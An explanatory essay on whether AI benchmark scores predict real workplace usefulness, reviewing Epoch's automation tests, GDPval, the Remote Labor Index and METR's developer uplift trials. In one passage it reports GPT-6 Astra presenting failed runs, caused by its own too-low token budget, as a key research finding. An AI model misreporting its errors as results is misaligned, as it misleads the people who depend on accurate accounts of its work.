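Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed picking tasks that people do regularly at work, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve. Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job, and AI agents failed every task.

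Epoch then ran a larger study, which Mantell and Stewart describe. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

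Epoch graded the work by the standards it sets for its staff, with 100% meaning it would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements first.

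A small error of judgement can ruin a piece of research. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six recent models, whose work was again graded by hand. None of them met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that models may be poor at checking themselves.

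Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. The 17-point gap is probably too large to be luck. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points from task to task, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points. But the tasks come from one small research organisation, and the graders were judging work that might replace their own.

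No model fully met the standard on any task, but Epoch had earlier removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always look unautomated.

The models might rank differently in another workplace. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. A lead of 2.9 points on 206 tasks could easily be due to chance, and both models lost points when their safety filters blocked a task. Still, the results don't support the idea that Fable is far ahead at professional work in general.

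### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two better-known benchmarks of paid work give very different results. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that clients had already paid freelancers on the website Upwork to do. The table compares both with APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, using details and scores that Brand and Burnham collected in February 2026.

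| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Source | Professionals wrote them | Real freelance projects | Professionals wrote them, then made them harder for models |
| Typical work | Research and writing | Design, video, audio and 3D models | Banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Grader | Experts compare the result with a person's | Experts compare the result with a person's | A model checks a list of facts |
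| Best score | 74% | 4% | 30% |

The scoring rules explain little of the gap between 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, because both count ties in the AI's favor. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of GDPval comparisons and called another 14% a tie, which gives the 74%. Graders for the Remote Labor Index ask whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

The kind of work matters more. Most of the freelance projects involve producing pictures, sound or video, which models did much less well than text. The mix is like this because the makers chose projects that graders could judge by looking or listening. The projects are also long and have many parts. One required a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features, and took the freelancer 60 hours. If a system had a 70% chance of making each of those six pieces acceptably, independently of the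 others, it would succeed at all six only 12% of the time.

The software available to the models also held them back. Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux desktop that the testers provided, so the models had to use less capable programs. In the first tests, they also had only an hour per project. The testers later extended the limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so the original set-up can't fully explain the low scores.

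GDPval is easier in ways that make it less like a job. It supplies only the files needed for each task, while APEX-Agents mixes them with duplicates and unfinished projects. About 5% of GDPval's tasks ask for forecasts or plans about a period that has already passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

The two benchmarks differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much each difference contributes. Brand and Burnham consider the Remote Labor Index more realistic because its tasks were real projects, but they don't think a high score on any of the three benchmarks would show that AI can take over a whole profession. If scores do get high, they expect people to delegate more of the work and spend more of their time planning and checking it.

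The February scores are also a poor guide to current models. By late September, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best result on APEX-Agents was 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points. Mercor had revised the benchmark since February, which may explain some of the rise from 30%.

The gap between Epoch's 82% and the Remote Labor Index's 4% is smaller than it looks. Epoch measures the share of requirements that a piece of work meets, while the index measures the share of whole projects that are good enough. If Epoch had counted only tasks that met its full standard, all six models would have scored zero.

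### Developers with and without AI

A model that can't finish a job alone may still help a skilled person do it. METR tested this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. If developers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI mostly on easy tasks, which would have made it seem to speed them up.

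Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still thought it had cut it by about 20%. Their mistake is a reason to be careful with surveys. In a survey METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, at the median, though METR doubted that the effect was so large.

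The trial found the slowdown in one group of developers using the tools of early 2025. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what would happen if other researchers repeated the trial, assuming that effects vary as much between trials as they do in medicine and economics. The results could range from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more. The trial is therefore much better evidence that developers can misjudge the effect of AI than that AI slows developers down in general.

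METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimated cut for the new developers was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither estimate rules out that AI had no effect.

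METR doesn't trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20.

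Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%. If the developer doesn't submit the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no saving, even though the submitted tasks were correctly assigned at random to be done with or without AI.

The data had other problems. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long a task took. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, and by more than the raw results suggest, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

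Even perfect timing wouldn't show how much more useful the developers had become, because people choose different work when they have AI. METR therefore distinguishes between the speed-up on tasks people already did, the speed-up on tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. For example, a developer might use AI to build a chart in an hour when making it by hand would have taken a week. The speed-up is about 40 times, but the gain in value is small if the chart was never worth a day's work.

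### Comparing one model with another

Researchers can avoid asking anyone to work without AI by comparing two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for further training a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

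Everyone did the same task, so participants couldn't hold back tasks that AI was good at. But a single task can't show how much the newer model helps with work in general, and this one suited AI well because a script's speed is easy to measure. The recorded time also included only participants' active work, so the figure doesn't show how much sooner they finished.

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, a US export control directive made the model unavailable to all customers for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the interruption to compare the same developers doing their own work with and without Fable 5.

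Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. To account for other changes during those weeks, Hua compared them with a control group of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 throughout. Programmers on GitHub propose changes to a project through pull requests, which become part of the project when merged. With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

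Hua also examined five ordinary model upgrades, with 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. After developers switched to the newer model, the share of their pull requests that were merged fell by 0.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 1.9-point fall to a 0.2-point rise. Across a set of six upgrades, the number merged per week rose by 2.4%, with an interval from a 4.9% fall to a 10.2% rise.

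The share of pull requests that get merged is a weak measure of usefulness. It had little room to rise, because Fable 5's future users already had 93% of their pull requests merged within a week before it came out. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore shows that a developer was satisfied, but not that the code was good or took less time to write. Developers also used Fable 5 for only about a quarter of their pull requests once it was available again.

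The weekly count has no ceiling, and its result is harder to explain away. If newer models had made developers 1.8 times as productive across all their work, a rise of more than 10% should have been visible. Hua suggests that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model could already do. That would also reconcile the study with METR's pilot, where a better model could keep making the script faster for hours. A higher score may make very little difference to the routine changes that fill most of a developer's week, even if it matters a great deal on work that the older model finds difficult.

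### Checkable and open-ended work

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. If they are right, benchmark scores will become worse predictors of usefulness in real work, because most benchmarks consist of questions whose answers are easy to check.

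There is good evidence that AI systems are better at well-defined tasks than at tasks that require judgement. In Epoch's October study, the leading models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst when they had to design an experiment or interpret a result. Models also did badly on METR's own judgement tasks, such as designing useful evaluations. When METR described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1, it limited the claim to "verifiable tasks".

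The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Models have also improved at open-ended work. No program can check most of the work in GDPval, but by February experts judged the best model's output at least as good as a professional's in about three quarters of comparisons. In Epoch's studies, the leading Claude model rose from 65% in October to 82% in November. OpenAI's leading model stayed at 65%, although the newer version ranks higher on Epoch's index, so the two companies' results support opposite conclusions about whether the gap is growing. One month and a handful of tasks are too little evidence to show which result is typical.

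The answer also depends on how people measure the gap. Suppose scores for a line of models rise from 40% to 80% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 30% on open-ended ones. The difference between the scores has grown from 30 points to 50, but their ratio has fallen from 4 to about 2.7. Once models reach 100% on the checkable tasks, the difference in points can only shrink, even if the models keep getting better at that kind of work.

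Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan therefore have good reason to warn against judging open-ended work by tests with checkable answers. To show that the gap between the two is growing, they would need results for both kinds of task from several generations of models, measured on a scale that both sides accept.

### Predictions fixed in advance

A direct test of whether scores predict usefulness would start with a written forecast. Before Epoch's November study, someone could have used the capability index to predict that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would do about equally well, and would have been wrong by 17 points. Without a forecast, a defender of the index can say afterwards that it was never meant to cover graphic design, and a critic can pick the worst mismatch out of dozens of comparisons.

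Fixing the analysis in advance matters for the same reason. If a researcher tries 20 independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. Hua tried many versions of the Fable 5 comparison, and one showed a statistically significant rise of 3.6 points. Hua reported it alongside the others and gave it no special weight, but a researcher who wanted to show that the model helped could have published only that version.

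A useful study would cover many jobs and models and test whether benchmark scores predict people's results with a model better than something simpler, such as its release date. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so a buyer learns nothing extra from a benchmark that predicts no better than the release date.

Such studies needn't be very expensive. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes keeping a set of about 50 tasks and paying engineers to do them with each new model. If the tasks take an hour each on average, a round would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as cybersecurity. The engineers would have to swap tasks between rounds, since people solve a problem faster the second time, whichever model they use.
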